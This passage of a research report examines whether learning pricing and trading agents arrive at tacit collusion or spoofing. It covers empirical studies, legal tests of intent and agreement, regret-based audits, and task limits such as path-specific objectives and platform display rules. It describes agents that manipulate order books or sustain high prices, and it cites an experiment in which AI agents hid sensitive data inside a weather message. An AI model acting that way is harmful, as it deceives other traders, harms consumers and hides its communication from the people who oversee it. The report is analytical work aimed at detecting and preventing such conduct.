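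This is consistent with the German result, because most of the few AI stations probably competed with stations that did not use AI, and in Germany a single adopter in a two-station market made no difference either. The Swedish data do weaken one part of the German argument, because they suggest that fast matching of price cuts is poor evidence that a program has learned anything. Three of Sweden's four major chains used rule-based programs from outside suppliers, and in markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

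People can also hinder collusion by algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm colludes when it plays against itself. Between 45% and 86% of participants used it, depending on the version and stage of the experiment, but making it available did little to increase collusion. Some participants repeatedly overrode it and others undercut its prices, which discouraged adoption. The experiment may understate the risk outside the laboratory, because firms that expected such software to raise profits would have more reason to adopt it and not override it. German vendors of pricing software say that most of their customers already let it run without intervention.

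### Rules and speed in online shops

Amazon sellers can get higher prices by using programs that do not learn. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied sellers who began to use repricing tools, which change prices automatically. At first the effect was the opposite of the German one. These sellers cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

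The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers both use the rule "charge one cent less than the other" and have driven a $20 item down to $14. If one program resets to $20, the other immediately moves to $19.99, and the slow descent starts again. The average price over the cycle is well above $14. Musolff found that resetting does raise competitors' prices.

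Some of Klein's simulated Q-learners fell into similar cycles. Someone with only the price records could easily mistake one market for the other, even though a person wrote the rule in the first market and Klein's programs learned theirs.

Differences in how quickly firms change prices can raise prices even without resets. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected prices from five large online retailers. Their online appendix lists more than three million observations for seven brands of allergy medicine. The retailers changed prices at regular intervals that differed from firm to firm, and the faster ones seemed to use a rule based on their rivals' prices.

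A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells

100 − 10 × (own price) + 5 × (rival's price)

units a week. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $6.67 and earns $444. Now suppose that one firm can change its price only once a week, while the other reprices within minutes and always picks its most profitable reply. The slow firm knows that the other will partly follow any price cut, so cutting wins it fewer customers than before. Its best price is $7.14. The fast firm replies with $6.79, and they earn $446 and $460.

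Both prices are now above the competitive price, and the faster firm charges less. Prices rise because the slow firm can rely on the fast firm to respond to its price. Neither firm threatens the other or overlooks a profitable price cut, so this is neither collusion in Harrington's sense nor incomplete learning. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* makes the same point about commitment and notes that retailers often run their algorithms at fixed times, such as once an hour or once a day. In Brown and MacKay's model, simple pricing rules can also make mergers raise prices by more than they otherwise would.

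More recent work on Amazon suggests that pricing algorithms can either raise or lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers that set both prices and advertising bids. If their algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising, the sellers' costs fall, which can lower prices. The Amazon data fit this account, since prices were lower where algorithm use was high and shoppers found it hard to search. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that prices rose above the competitive level where shoppers compared more products. Berman gives toothpaste as an example of a product for which advertising matters more, and electronics as an example of one that people compare.

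This study also relies on inference to identify which sellers use an algorithm. The measure is based on correlations between prices, according to slides on the project by Zhao. Sellers who buy from the same wholesaler can have correlated prices without using any software, so the measure is bound to include some who set their prices by hand.

### Spoofers in the exchange's own records

Public order data usually do not identify who placed an order, so a spoofer's cancelled bid and its sale on the other side of the book look like the work of two unrelated traders. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, avoided this problem by using a complete record of orders and trades on the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts.

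Lee and colleagues looked for orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look lopsided under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time. Roughly half of these orders accompanied day trading. The targets tended to be volatile, low-priced shares in small companies whose management disclosed little. Lee and colleagues report that spoofing brought in "substantial extra profits". Once the exchange changed what it disclosed about the book, spoofing orders became far less common. In Wang and colleagues' simulated market, hiding part of the book also made spoofing less common.

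Account numbers identify traders but not their intent. Lee and colleagues labelled an order as spoofing if it met fixed thresholds and formed part of a suspicious sequence of actions, so their counts depend on the thresholds they chose. The records also cannot show whether a person or a program was trading through an account.

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) used order data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that did not identify the accounts placing the orders. They trained a neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after a new order arrived, based on 31 measures of recent activity, including the size of orders and their distance from the midpoint. They then calculated that a spoofer could have expected to gain from 31% of the large orders.

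This figure measures the opportunity for spoofing, since an honest buyer's large bid can move the price as well as a fake one. But Fabre and Challet consider spoofing more likely on such exchanges, which lack strong regulation and surveillance. They also argue that real spoofers rarely place large orders at the best price, because the orders may be filled. This is a problem for Cartea and colleagues' model, in which the manipulative order is placed at the best price. It fits better with Byrd's simulated agent, which placed its bids below the best bid.

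### Two programs that people built to spoof

The two best-documented spoofing programs did not learn the strategy. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, commissioned his in 2011. According to the appeals court's 2017 opinion in his case, the programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy and pump the market. The program placed large orders on one side of the order book and, on the other, a small order that Coscia wanted filled. It cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as part of one traded, or once the small order had filled.

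Navinder Sarao traded futures on an American share index from his family's home in London. According to the US authorities' 2015 complaints, he had commercial trading software adapted for him. His program placed several large sell orders at different prices a few ticks above the best ask and moved them with the market, so that they stayed visible but rarely traded. He also asked for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. The authorities linked his trading to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but how much he contributed is still disputed.

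The manipulation is visible in both programs' specifications. Coscia's cancellation rules make no sense for a trader who wants the large orders to fill. Byrd's agent acts on a table of learned values and has no equivalent rule in its code.

### Whether any deployed agent has learned this alone

As of October 2026, no regulator, court or researcher had publicly confirmed that a deployed agent had learned spoofing or tacit collusion by itself. The German petrol study comes closest, but it doesn't identify the programs or show how they arrived at their prices.

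The UK's Competition and Markets Authority lists autonomous coordination by AI systems among the ways algorithms can raise prices, according to a 2026 legal survey published by Mondaq. However, the enforcement cases in the survey mostly involve people who agreed on prices or companies that pooled confidential data. In one, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

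The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no program has ever learned to spoof on its own. Such a program would send the same kinds of orders as Coscia's, and investigators who found them would first look for a person who had asked for the spoofing. A firm that discovered its own software spoofing would have little reason to disclose it.

Better labels on market data would help investigators narrow their search. In 2023, South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced that high-frequency algorithmic traders would have to register with the Korea Exchange, which would give each an identifier code. Investigators can use the codes to tell which orders came from a registered algorithmic trader, but not whether the algorithm learned its strategy or a person wrote it.

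Telling those apart requires the firm's internal records. The most useful are the reward the agent trained on, any instructions or hand-written rules, and saved copies of its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into an action) from different stages of training. If an early copy does not respond to price cuts, a later one punishes them, and nobody edited the program in between, the agent probably learned to punish. For the German stations, such records could show whether the change after about a year came from the software or from its users.

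Investigators could also repeat Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut against a copy of a deployed pricing agent, with its learning switched off. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities run simulated scenarios of this kind before firms use an algorithm. A retailer could run a version of the test in the live market by cutting its own prices at random times and watching how competitors respond. This would not require access to anyone's code, but it would show only that competitors retaliate, and could not distinguish a learned rule from a hand-written price-matching rule.

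The equivalent test for a trading agent is to retrain it in a simulator where other traders ignore its unfilled orders. Mizuta's algorithm stopped finding manipulative strategies once its trades no longer moved prices. If the retrained agent stopped placing large bids that it later cancelled, while an agent trained in a market that reacts kept placing them, the bids were probably profitable because they influenced other traders. Investigators would still have to check the training records to rule out that somebody had built the pattern in.

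## Intent and agreement in the law

If investigators proved that a deployed agent had learned to spoof, or that two agents had learned to keep prices high, without any person planning it, a court would still have to decide whether anyone had broken the law. In the United States, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, and price-fixing requires an agreement. An agent trained only on profit does not obviously meet either requirement.

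### A trading agent that cancels its bids

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing in futures and similar contracts. Since 2010 the Act has defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Older, general bans on manipulation and fraud cover spoofing in shares, and they also depend on the trader's state of mind. One reason for this focus on state of mind, according to *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* (Ashton, 2021), is that most attempts at manipulation fail, so a rule that punished only successful ones would miss most offenders.

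A firm's profit-trained agent might start placing large bids and cancelling them, as Byrd's did, without anyone at the firm knowing. Byrd calls this unintentional spoofing, which is close to a contradiction under the American definition. The agent is not a legal person, its programmers intended only that it make money, and no employee intended the cancellations. Programs that people designed to spoof were easier to judge, because someone had asked for the cancellations.

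The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, said in 2013 guidance that spoofing under this provision requires a degree of intent beyond recklessness. A separate 2011 rule covers the reckless use of a manipulative or deceptive device, so a firm that ignored obvious warning signs could face a charge under that rule instead.

The answer could change if the managers learn how the agent trades. If a compliance officer shows them that, after placing large bids, the agent nearly always sells and then cancels the bids, and they leave it running, a prosecutor can make the untested argument that they have adopted its strategy. Showing that they expected the bids to be cancelled would not be enough, because honest market makers also expect to cancel most of their orders. The prosecutor would need evidence that the managers understood that the bids made money by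 misleading other traders.

### Misleading signals under European rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 relies less on intent. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and this part of the definition does not mention intent. The Regulation expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal liability is narrower, since the accompanying directive requires EU countries to criminalise only serious, intentional manipulation.

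Under these rules, the firm in the example could face a penalty for what its agent did before Monday. The firm's ignorance might reduce the penalty but would not be a defence in itself.

Intention is hard to remove from the test completely, though. A spoofer's bid for 1,800 shares is a real offer while it stands, because anyone can sell to the spoofer. It misleads others only because the spoofer plans to cancel it before anyone sells. The EU's own list of manipulative practices describes spoof orders as ones placed with no intention of executing them.

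Investigators can test how a trained agent behaves instead of trying to establish what it planned. They can run a copy in a simulator, let the market price fall towards the agent's large bid, and see whether the agent cancels the bid. If it regularly does, the bid is not a meaningful offer to buy. The test is less clear for the Amazon market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model, which manipulates the book but aims to have its large bid filled.

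### Two pricing agents and no agreement

Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices". The EU's Court of Justice defined these in 1972 as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. It added in 1975 that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans.

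Suppose two shops each train a separate agent on public prices and their own profits, and after some months both agents charge close to the monopoly price. The shops have never communicated, and each decided alone to use its software, so an American court would have no agreement to find. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) states that collusion without communication is not illegal under current American legal theory. A European authority would have to show contact between the shops, which would be difficult unless a court accepted the price changes as a form of communication.

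Discovering the pattern afterwards matters less here than in the spoofing case. If one shop finds that its agent would answer a price cut with a price war, and leaves it running, it has done no more than a human manager who decides not to undercut a rival because he expects it to respond, which is lawful. The position changes if the shops discuss their discovery and promise to leave both agents running, because that is an ordinary agreement.

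The 2016 *Eturas* case lies between these situations. A Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts. The Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting or reporting the matter. An agency that knew and stayed silent could therefore be liable, but only because the platform had provided the contact.

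Agents could also create such contact themselves. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an experiment in which AI agents hid sensitive information in an innocuous message about the weather. If the shops' agents did this, the shops could hardly claim that their systems had acted independently. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat an algorithm much like an employee, as something the firm controls and is responsible for. An authority would still have to show that the agent's conduct amounted to an agreement or a concerted practice.

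Britain's CMA can open a market investigation and remedy harmful coordination without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding. Germany's competition authority gained a comparable power in 2023. Both authorities can use these powers to change how a market works, but not to fine firms for past prices.

### Shared software and the RealPage case

Most enforcement in 2025 and 2026 concerned competitors that used the same pricing service. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software used confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases. RealPage also hosted meetings at which competitors shared such information.

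The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are that RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old
- avoid models that estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state
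- remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices
- accept a court-appointed monitor

RealPage paid no damages in this settlement and did not admit wrongdoing. Renters brought a separate case, and in October 2026 a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to their settlements, worth $359,925,000, with 41 landlords and property managers, who also deny wrongdoing. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that these settlements do not cover RealPage and that the renters' case against it continues. Several states are pursuing their own claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

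American courts have also focused on the pooling of confidential data. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim by hotel guests against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster, the allegations that mattered were that the hotels gave current, non-public data to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations very often. In 2025, a different appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the two decisions as a disagreement between the courts, while Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that these claims survive early dismissal if the plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data and otherwise fail. The Atlantic City ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and the allegations have not yet been proved.

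The two shops in the example would comply with every data restriction in the RealPage settlement, because their agents use only public prices and their own sales. A monitor checking for confidential data would find no violation even if the shops charged the monopoly price.

Language models make the boundary less clear. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Glad, who heads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, discusses competitors that give confidential information to the same model. He notes that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could carry information between competitors. If the competitors knew this, the department might treat the model as the centre of a conspiracy. In his view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers charged high prices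 without any such exchange, so this theory would not apply to them. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* adds that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

European authorities are mostly pursuing shared data too. The CMA is investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott exchanged sensitive information through a data tool owned by CoStar. According to Osborne Clarke, it has not yet decided whether there is enough evidence to set out formal objections. In Denmark, the competition authority formally warned the provider of an AI accounting assistant in May 2026. One of its findings, according to Bristows, was that the assistant suggested higher prices to Copenhagen carpenters who charged less than the local average.

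Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official confirmed a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms in March 2026. The official stressed that the Commission need not prove a formal agreement. It must still show a concerted practice or an exchange of information, and the two shops have avoided both.

### The California and New York statutes

A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring someone to adopt the price it recommends. An algorithm is "common" if two or more people use it and it draws on competitors' data, which can include public data. The definition could therefore cover an agent that two shops get from the same vendor, but the shops would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. The law also makes it easier for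 plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners. This goes further than California's law, because recklessness is enough and using the software can itself be the violation. An agent that one landlord trains on its own records should still fall outside the law, because it doesn't collect data from other owners. Another New York law requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. This may help customers spot personalised prices, but it doesn't address collusion.

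### Whether existing duties are enough

Lawmakers could close the gaps with new liability rules, such as making a firm liable for any spoofing by its agent, or for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The best argument for such rules is that a test of intent gives firms a reason not to study their agents, because what they learn may make them liable. A negligence rule would remove this incentive, because failing to study the agent would itself be evidence against the firm.

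Financial firms already have duties that partly serve this purpose. EU rules require investment firms that use trading algorithms to test them, monitor their orders for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once. American brokers must supervise their trading and control the risks of giving customers or programs access to an exchange. A regulator can punish a breach of these duties without deciding what an agent intended. Strict liability could also catch honest market makers whose cancelled orders happened to mislead someone, and some of them might offer to trade less in response. Better enforcement of existing duties may therefore be enough for spoofing, at least for the firms they cover.

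The same argument is much weaker for pricing. Shops generally have no comparable duty to test their pricing programs. Even if they had one, a compliance team that found two independent agents charging high prices would not have found a breach of competition law. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that UK guidance from March 2026 makes firms responsible for their AI agents under consumer law. However, this responsibility matters only if an agent has done something unlawful.

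The CMA also advises businesses to test how the wording of prompts affects prices and to consider explicit anti-collusion instructions. The advice on testing fits Fish and colleagues' results well. Anti-collusion instructions may achieve little by themselves, since the ban on collusion in the *Institutional AI* experiment did not work.

### Auditing prices instead of looking for an agreement

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms based on how they behave. Courts look for communication between people partly because they cannot inspect a manager's private strategy, but they can inspect a program. As Hartline and colleagues summarise the proposal, an examiner would read the code or feed the program invented market data and observe its response. One sign of collusion would be a rule for punishing a competitor that cuts its price.

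Such a rule is easier to describe than to recognise. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the trained sellers responded to a price cut to 1.62 by charging about 1.54. This could be punishment, but it is also nearly the most profitable reply for a seller that considers only the current round. To distinguish the two, the examiner would have to test other rival prices. If the rival charged 1.78, a seller considering only the current round would undercut to about 1.61, whereas a colluding seller would stay at 1.78. Reading the code would not help much with a neural network, whose strategy is spread across its numerical weights. A test for punishment also would not detect a seller that always charges 1.78, although its customers pay the same high price.

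Hartline and colleagues would audit sales records instead. Their measure, calibrated regret, is the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing each price it used with a better one, assuming the competitor's prices stayed the same. In the two-firm example from the start of the report, each firm earns 6 when both charge the high price and would have earned 9 by undercutting. Its regret is 3 per round, so it fails the audit. When both charge the low price, neither could have done better, so both pass. The auditor does not have to know whether threats sustain the high price or the sellers never learned to undercut.

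A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price. The following invented figures, for a seller that charges 10 on busy days and 5 on quiet days, show what it can miss:

| | Actual profit | Profit at 5 | Profit at 9 | Profit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Quiet day | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 35 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

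No single price would have beaten the seller's average of 35, so the simpler measure shows no regret. But charging 9 instead of 10 on busy days would have raised the average to 40, and calibrated regret detects this missed gain. Hartline and colleagues also construct a market in which one seller manipulates a learning algorithm into charging high prices much of the time, while both sellers look blameless by the simpler measure.

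The auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned, so the original proposal, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), requires each seller to record additional data in every round: its price, its sales and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price. If the algorithm chose a price with a probability of 5%, the auditor can count each sale at that price twenty times to estimate what the seller would have sold by always charging it. The proposal also requires every price to have some chance of being chosen, which forces sellers to try prices they do not want. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes the least favourable assumption that the data allow about prices the seller never tried.

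A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a price of 1.78 is well above the competitive level for sellers with a cost of 1, but it would look competitive if the auditor believed their cost was 1.35. Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations with Q-learners, whose estimated regret was high when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely and low when the range of possible costs was too wide. They conclude that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which would make the audit slower and easier to dispute.

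The audit also raises a question of fairness, because it would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. A petrol station manager who keeps prices high because the station across the road would match any cut is acting lawfully, but a program that did the same could fail the audit. The difference may be justifiable, because a court can hardly order a manager to ignore how competitors will react, but a firm can retrain or replace a program that fails.

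## Which limits on the task prevent the behaviour

An agent that fails an audit will probably learn the same behaviour again if it is retrained with the same reward, actions and market, so something about the task has to change. One proposal is to keep the task narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that developers can offer even very advanced AI as a set of services, each performing a bounded task, without building agents that pursue open-ended goals.

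### What Drexler's argument covers

Training a system hard for one task tends to narrow what it can do. An efficient translation program never plans vehicle routes, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translations. If the objective ends with the task, the system also has no incentive to influence distant or later events.

Drexler's argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises the system for the resources it uses and for unintended effects on people. Calvano and colleagues' sellers have a bounded objective, but their reward includes no penalty for harm to customers, so the high prices in that market are not a counterexample to the full argument. They do refute a shortened version, in which a small action set and a fixed objective are enough to prevent the behaviour.

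Drexler also expected trouble with tasks that involve people. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to prolong conversations, and says that agents built to maximise money present "particularly difficult problems". An adviser trained to produce results has an incentive to manipulate its client into accepting its advice. Drexler would instead score advice by how well it would work if the client followed it, so that persuading the client would not raise the score. This is hard to apply to a trading agent, whose profit depends on other people's choices.

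The conditions he lists as helping AI systems collude describe the pricing experiments well: few participants, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He was writing about question-answering systems that might deceive their overseers, and a designer can make such systems numerous, varied and unable to see each other's answers. No single designer controls these conditions in a market. For example, German petrol stations can see each other's prices because the law requires it.

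### How a bounded reward favours influence

The incentive to influence others follows from four features of these tasks:

1. The reward covers only the agent's own profit.
2. That profit depends on what other traders or sellers do.
3. The agent's actions affect what they do.
4. Training therefore favours actions that change others' behaviour in a profitable direction.

The incentive for this behaviour requires no goal outside the task, but a learner may never find the actions that exploit it.

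A spoofer's large bid raises other traders' estimates of demand, so they bid more and the spoofer sells at a higher price, which increases its profit. A colluding seller's price today affects what its rival expects, and therefore the rival's price tomorrow and the seller's later profit. If the rival is a Q-learner, its "expectations" are entries in a table.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses causal graphs to identify what an agent may have an incentive to control. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Other traders' beliefs lie on such a chain.

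### Training without credit for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to manipulate by changing what the agent gets credit for. The paper calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. One example is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. A path-specific objective rewards the agent as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action.

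In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. With the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. It still uses the short route if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a trading agent trained this way could still sell into a price rise that others caused.

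In the spoofing example from the start of the report, the default action would be to place no large bid. The best bid would then have stayed at $10.00, so training would credit the sale of 200 shares with $2,000 instead of $2,002, and the large bid would add nothing to the agent's reward.

The method could also make the trader worse at legitimate work. A fund that wants to buy 50,000 shares usually splits the order, because other traders raise their prices when they see heavy demand. An agent that gets no credit for its effect on other traders' beliefs has no incentive to hide its demand, so its owner pays more. Designers could remove credit only for the influence of unfilled orders. That would preserve most of the benefit of order-splitting, but the agent could still manipulate the market through real trades, as in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model.

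For a seller, the objective would leave out how the rival responds to the seller's price. If both firms in the two-firm example trained this way, each would cut its price and earn 4 instead of 6. In Calvano and colleagues' market, returning to the competitive price would cost each seller about 30% of its profit. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, but a firm that adopted the method alone would start price wars with rivals that still retaliate.

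Designers also have to estimate what others would have done under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot reveal this beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Removing an incentive also does not remove side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues' method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. High prices can be a side effect too. Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers kept prices high even though they ignored the future and so already received no credit for a rival's later response.

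### Five simpler limits

Simpler restrictions differ in which behaviour they stop:

| Limit | Does it stop spoofing? | Does it stop high prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer actions | Yes, if the agent cannot leave orders in the book | No, unless it rules out the high prices themselves |
| Shorter horizon | Only if nothing after the current action counts | In some markets |
| Less memory | No | It stops retaliation, but prices can stay high |
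| Penalty from a detector | Partly, for patterns the detector recognises | Only with a different kind of detector |
| Replay of recorded data | Yes, until the agent learns in a market that reacts | Partly |

Limiting an agent's actions can prevent spoofing. Byrd's restricted agent could not spoof because it could not leave bids in the book. A market maker has to leave bids there, but it might be able to work with a cap on their size. If the book has 100 shares on each side, an agent whose unfilled bids never exceed 100 shares cannot make it buy-heavy by Cartea and colleagues' definition, though two such agents together could. In pricing tasks, high prices can arise even when agents have only two prices to choose from, so shortening the list of prices helps only if it removes the high ones. That amounts to a price cap, which somebody has to set.

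Shortening the horizon would prevent spoofing only if the horizon ended with the current action. A spoofer's bid can produce a profit within seconds, so ending the task after an hour makes no difference. Byrd's agent is rewarded only when it sells, so with a horizon that short it would have no reason to buy shares.

Prices fell in Calvano and colleagues' market when sellers gave less weight to future profit, but Asker and colleagues' sellers came close to the monopoly price while giving it no weight. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) simulates two Q-learning platforms that each charge both buyers and sellers. It reports collusion even with "a very small discount rate", which seems to mean that the platforms gave future profit little weight.

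Removing memory eliminated most of the extra profit in Calvano and colleagues' baseline, but it does not prevent high prices that come from incomplete learning. A spoofer needs little memory, because the order book shows its bids and its account shows its shares. An agent without access to that information could not manage honest orders either.

Of these limits, **a detector** comes closest to Drexler's second condition, because it penalises the agent for an effect on other people. Byrd's detector reduced the spoofing it could recognise, but a similar detector for retaliation would miss a seller that always charges the same high price.

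Hartline and colleagues' regret measure could serve as the penalty instead. In the two-firm example, the high price earns 6 per round with a regret of 3, and the low price earns 4 with no regret. Subtracting w times the regret from profit lowers the value of the high price to 6 − 3w, so the low price is better for any w above 2/3. Designers would need good estimates of costs and demand, and the firm would have to accept lower profits.

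**Recorded data.** Cartea and colleagues' argument about offline training implies that replaying historical orders removes the incentive to spoof only because nobody in the replay reacts to the agent. The incentive returns if the agent keeps learning after its release.

Sellers trained on a replay have a reason to undercut, because recorded rivals never retaliate, but the prices they learn depend on the record. If a rival charged 1.78 throughout, the most profitable price against that record is about 1.61. Two sellers trained on such records would both charge about 1.61, well above the competitive price of 1.47. If each were then retrained on the other's new price, they would charge about 1.53, and further rounds would bring them closer to 1.47.

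### Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices

The operator of an online marketplace can change the task for all its sellers at once. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tested two rules that decide which sellers appear to customers. The simpler rule shows customers only a fixed number of the lowest-priced sellers.

Customers then pay less but have fewer products to choose from. The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to Calvano and colleagues' market of two sellers with a cost of 1. Consumer surplus is the average benefit a customer gets from being able to buy, after paying the price.

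| Sellers' behaviour | Sellers shown | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 2 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| They compete | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They act as a cartel | 2 | 1.93 | 0.33 |
| They act as a cartel | 1 | 1.80 | 0.29 |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost to be shown, and customers gain about 40%. A cartel cuts its price too little to make up for the missing product, so customers lose about 11%. The rule also makes a cartel harder to sustain. With two sellers and one shown, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain it, compared with 0.39 without the rule. Calvano and colleagues' sellers used 0.95, so in theory the rule would not have stopped them from colluding.

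The second rule targets retaliation. The seller with the lowest price in the first round becomes the only one shown. It keeps its place as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.30 and both sellers plan to open at 1.78, but one opens at 1.68 instead, its rival must then charge less than 1.38 to replace it. The usual punishment in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a cut to about 1.54, would have no effect. Because the place is valuable and hard to lose, each seller wants to win it at the start, and in theory this competition drives the price down to cost even among very patient sellers.

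In simulations with Q-learning sellers, the first rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 35%, but in other cases customers lost more from reduced choice than they gained from lower prices. The second rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75%, and it worked even when the sellers weighted later profits heavily. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that such rules prevent the algorithms from taking turns and sharing the profits.

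The second rule reduces fairness and choice, since one seller gets all the customers. Johnson and colleagues' supplement to the published article describes one version that reopens the competition at random times and another that shows several sellers. With the demand figures used above, their condition for the latter to bring prices down to cost would require nearly 6,000 sellers when two products are shown, although fewer might be enough in practice. The platform must also want lower prices. If it takes a percentage of sales and the sellers' costs are close to zero, a rule that drives prices down to cost leaves it with almost no revenue.

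Later researchers let a learning algorithm design the display rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) reports that learned rules did better than the hand-written ones from 2020. It also considers rules that show only sellers below a price threshold, which are close to ideal for customers in theory but fragile if costs change unexpectedly. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) trains a rule that takes only the posted prices as input and must work without information about costs.

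These rules work only where an intermediary controls what buyers see. Stock exchanges have other options, such as hiding part of the order book or changing the tick size, but those also affect honest traders.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Competent sellers consider how rivals will respond to a price cut, and competent funds consider how the market will react to a large order. A limit that removed all such foresight would penalise ordinary skill, so a regulator or designer needs criteria for deciding which kinds of influence to stop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

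By these criteria, Byrd's unconstrained agent can reasonably be called a manipulator. Its training rewarded the behaviour. Its influence was covert, because other traders could see the large bids but not that the agent was likely to cancel them. Order-book traders lost heavily.

Intent is less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. An agent that uses a Q-table does no planning when it picks an action, though the table's entries include the later profit from a bid. Byrd's agent would meet the looser test used by Farquhar and colleagues, under which an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so.

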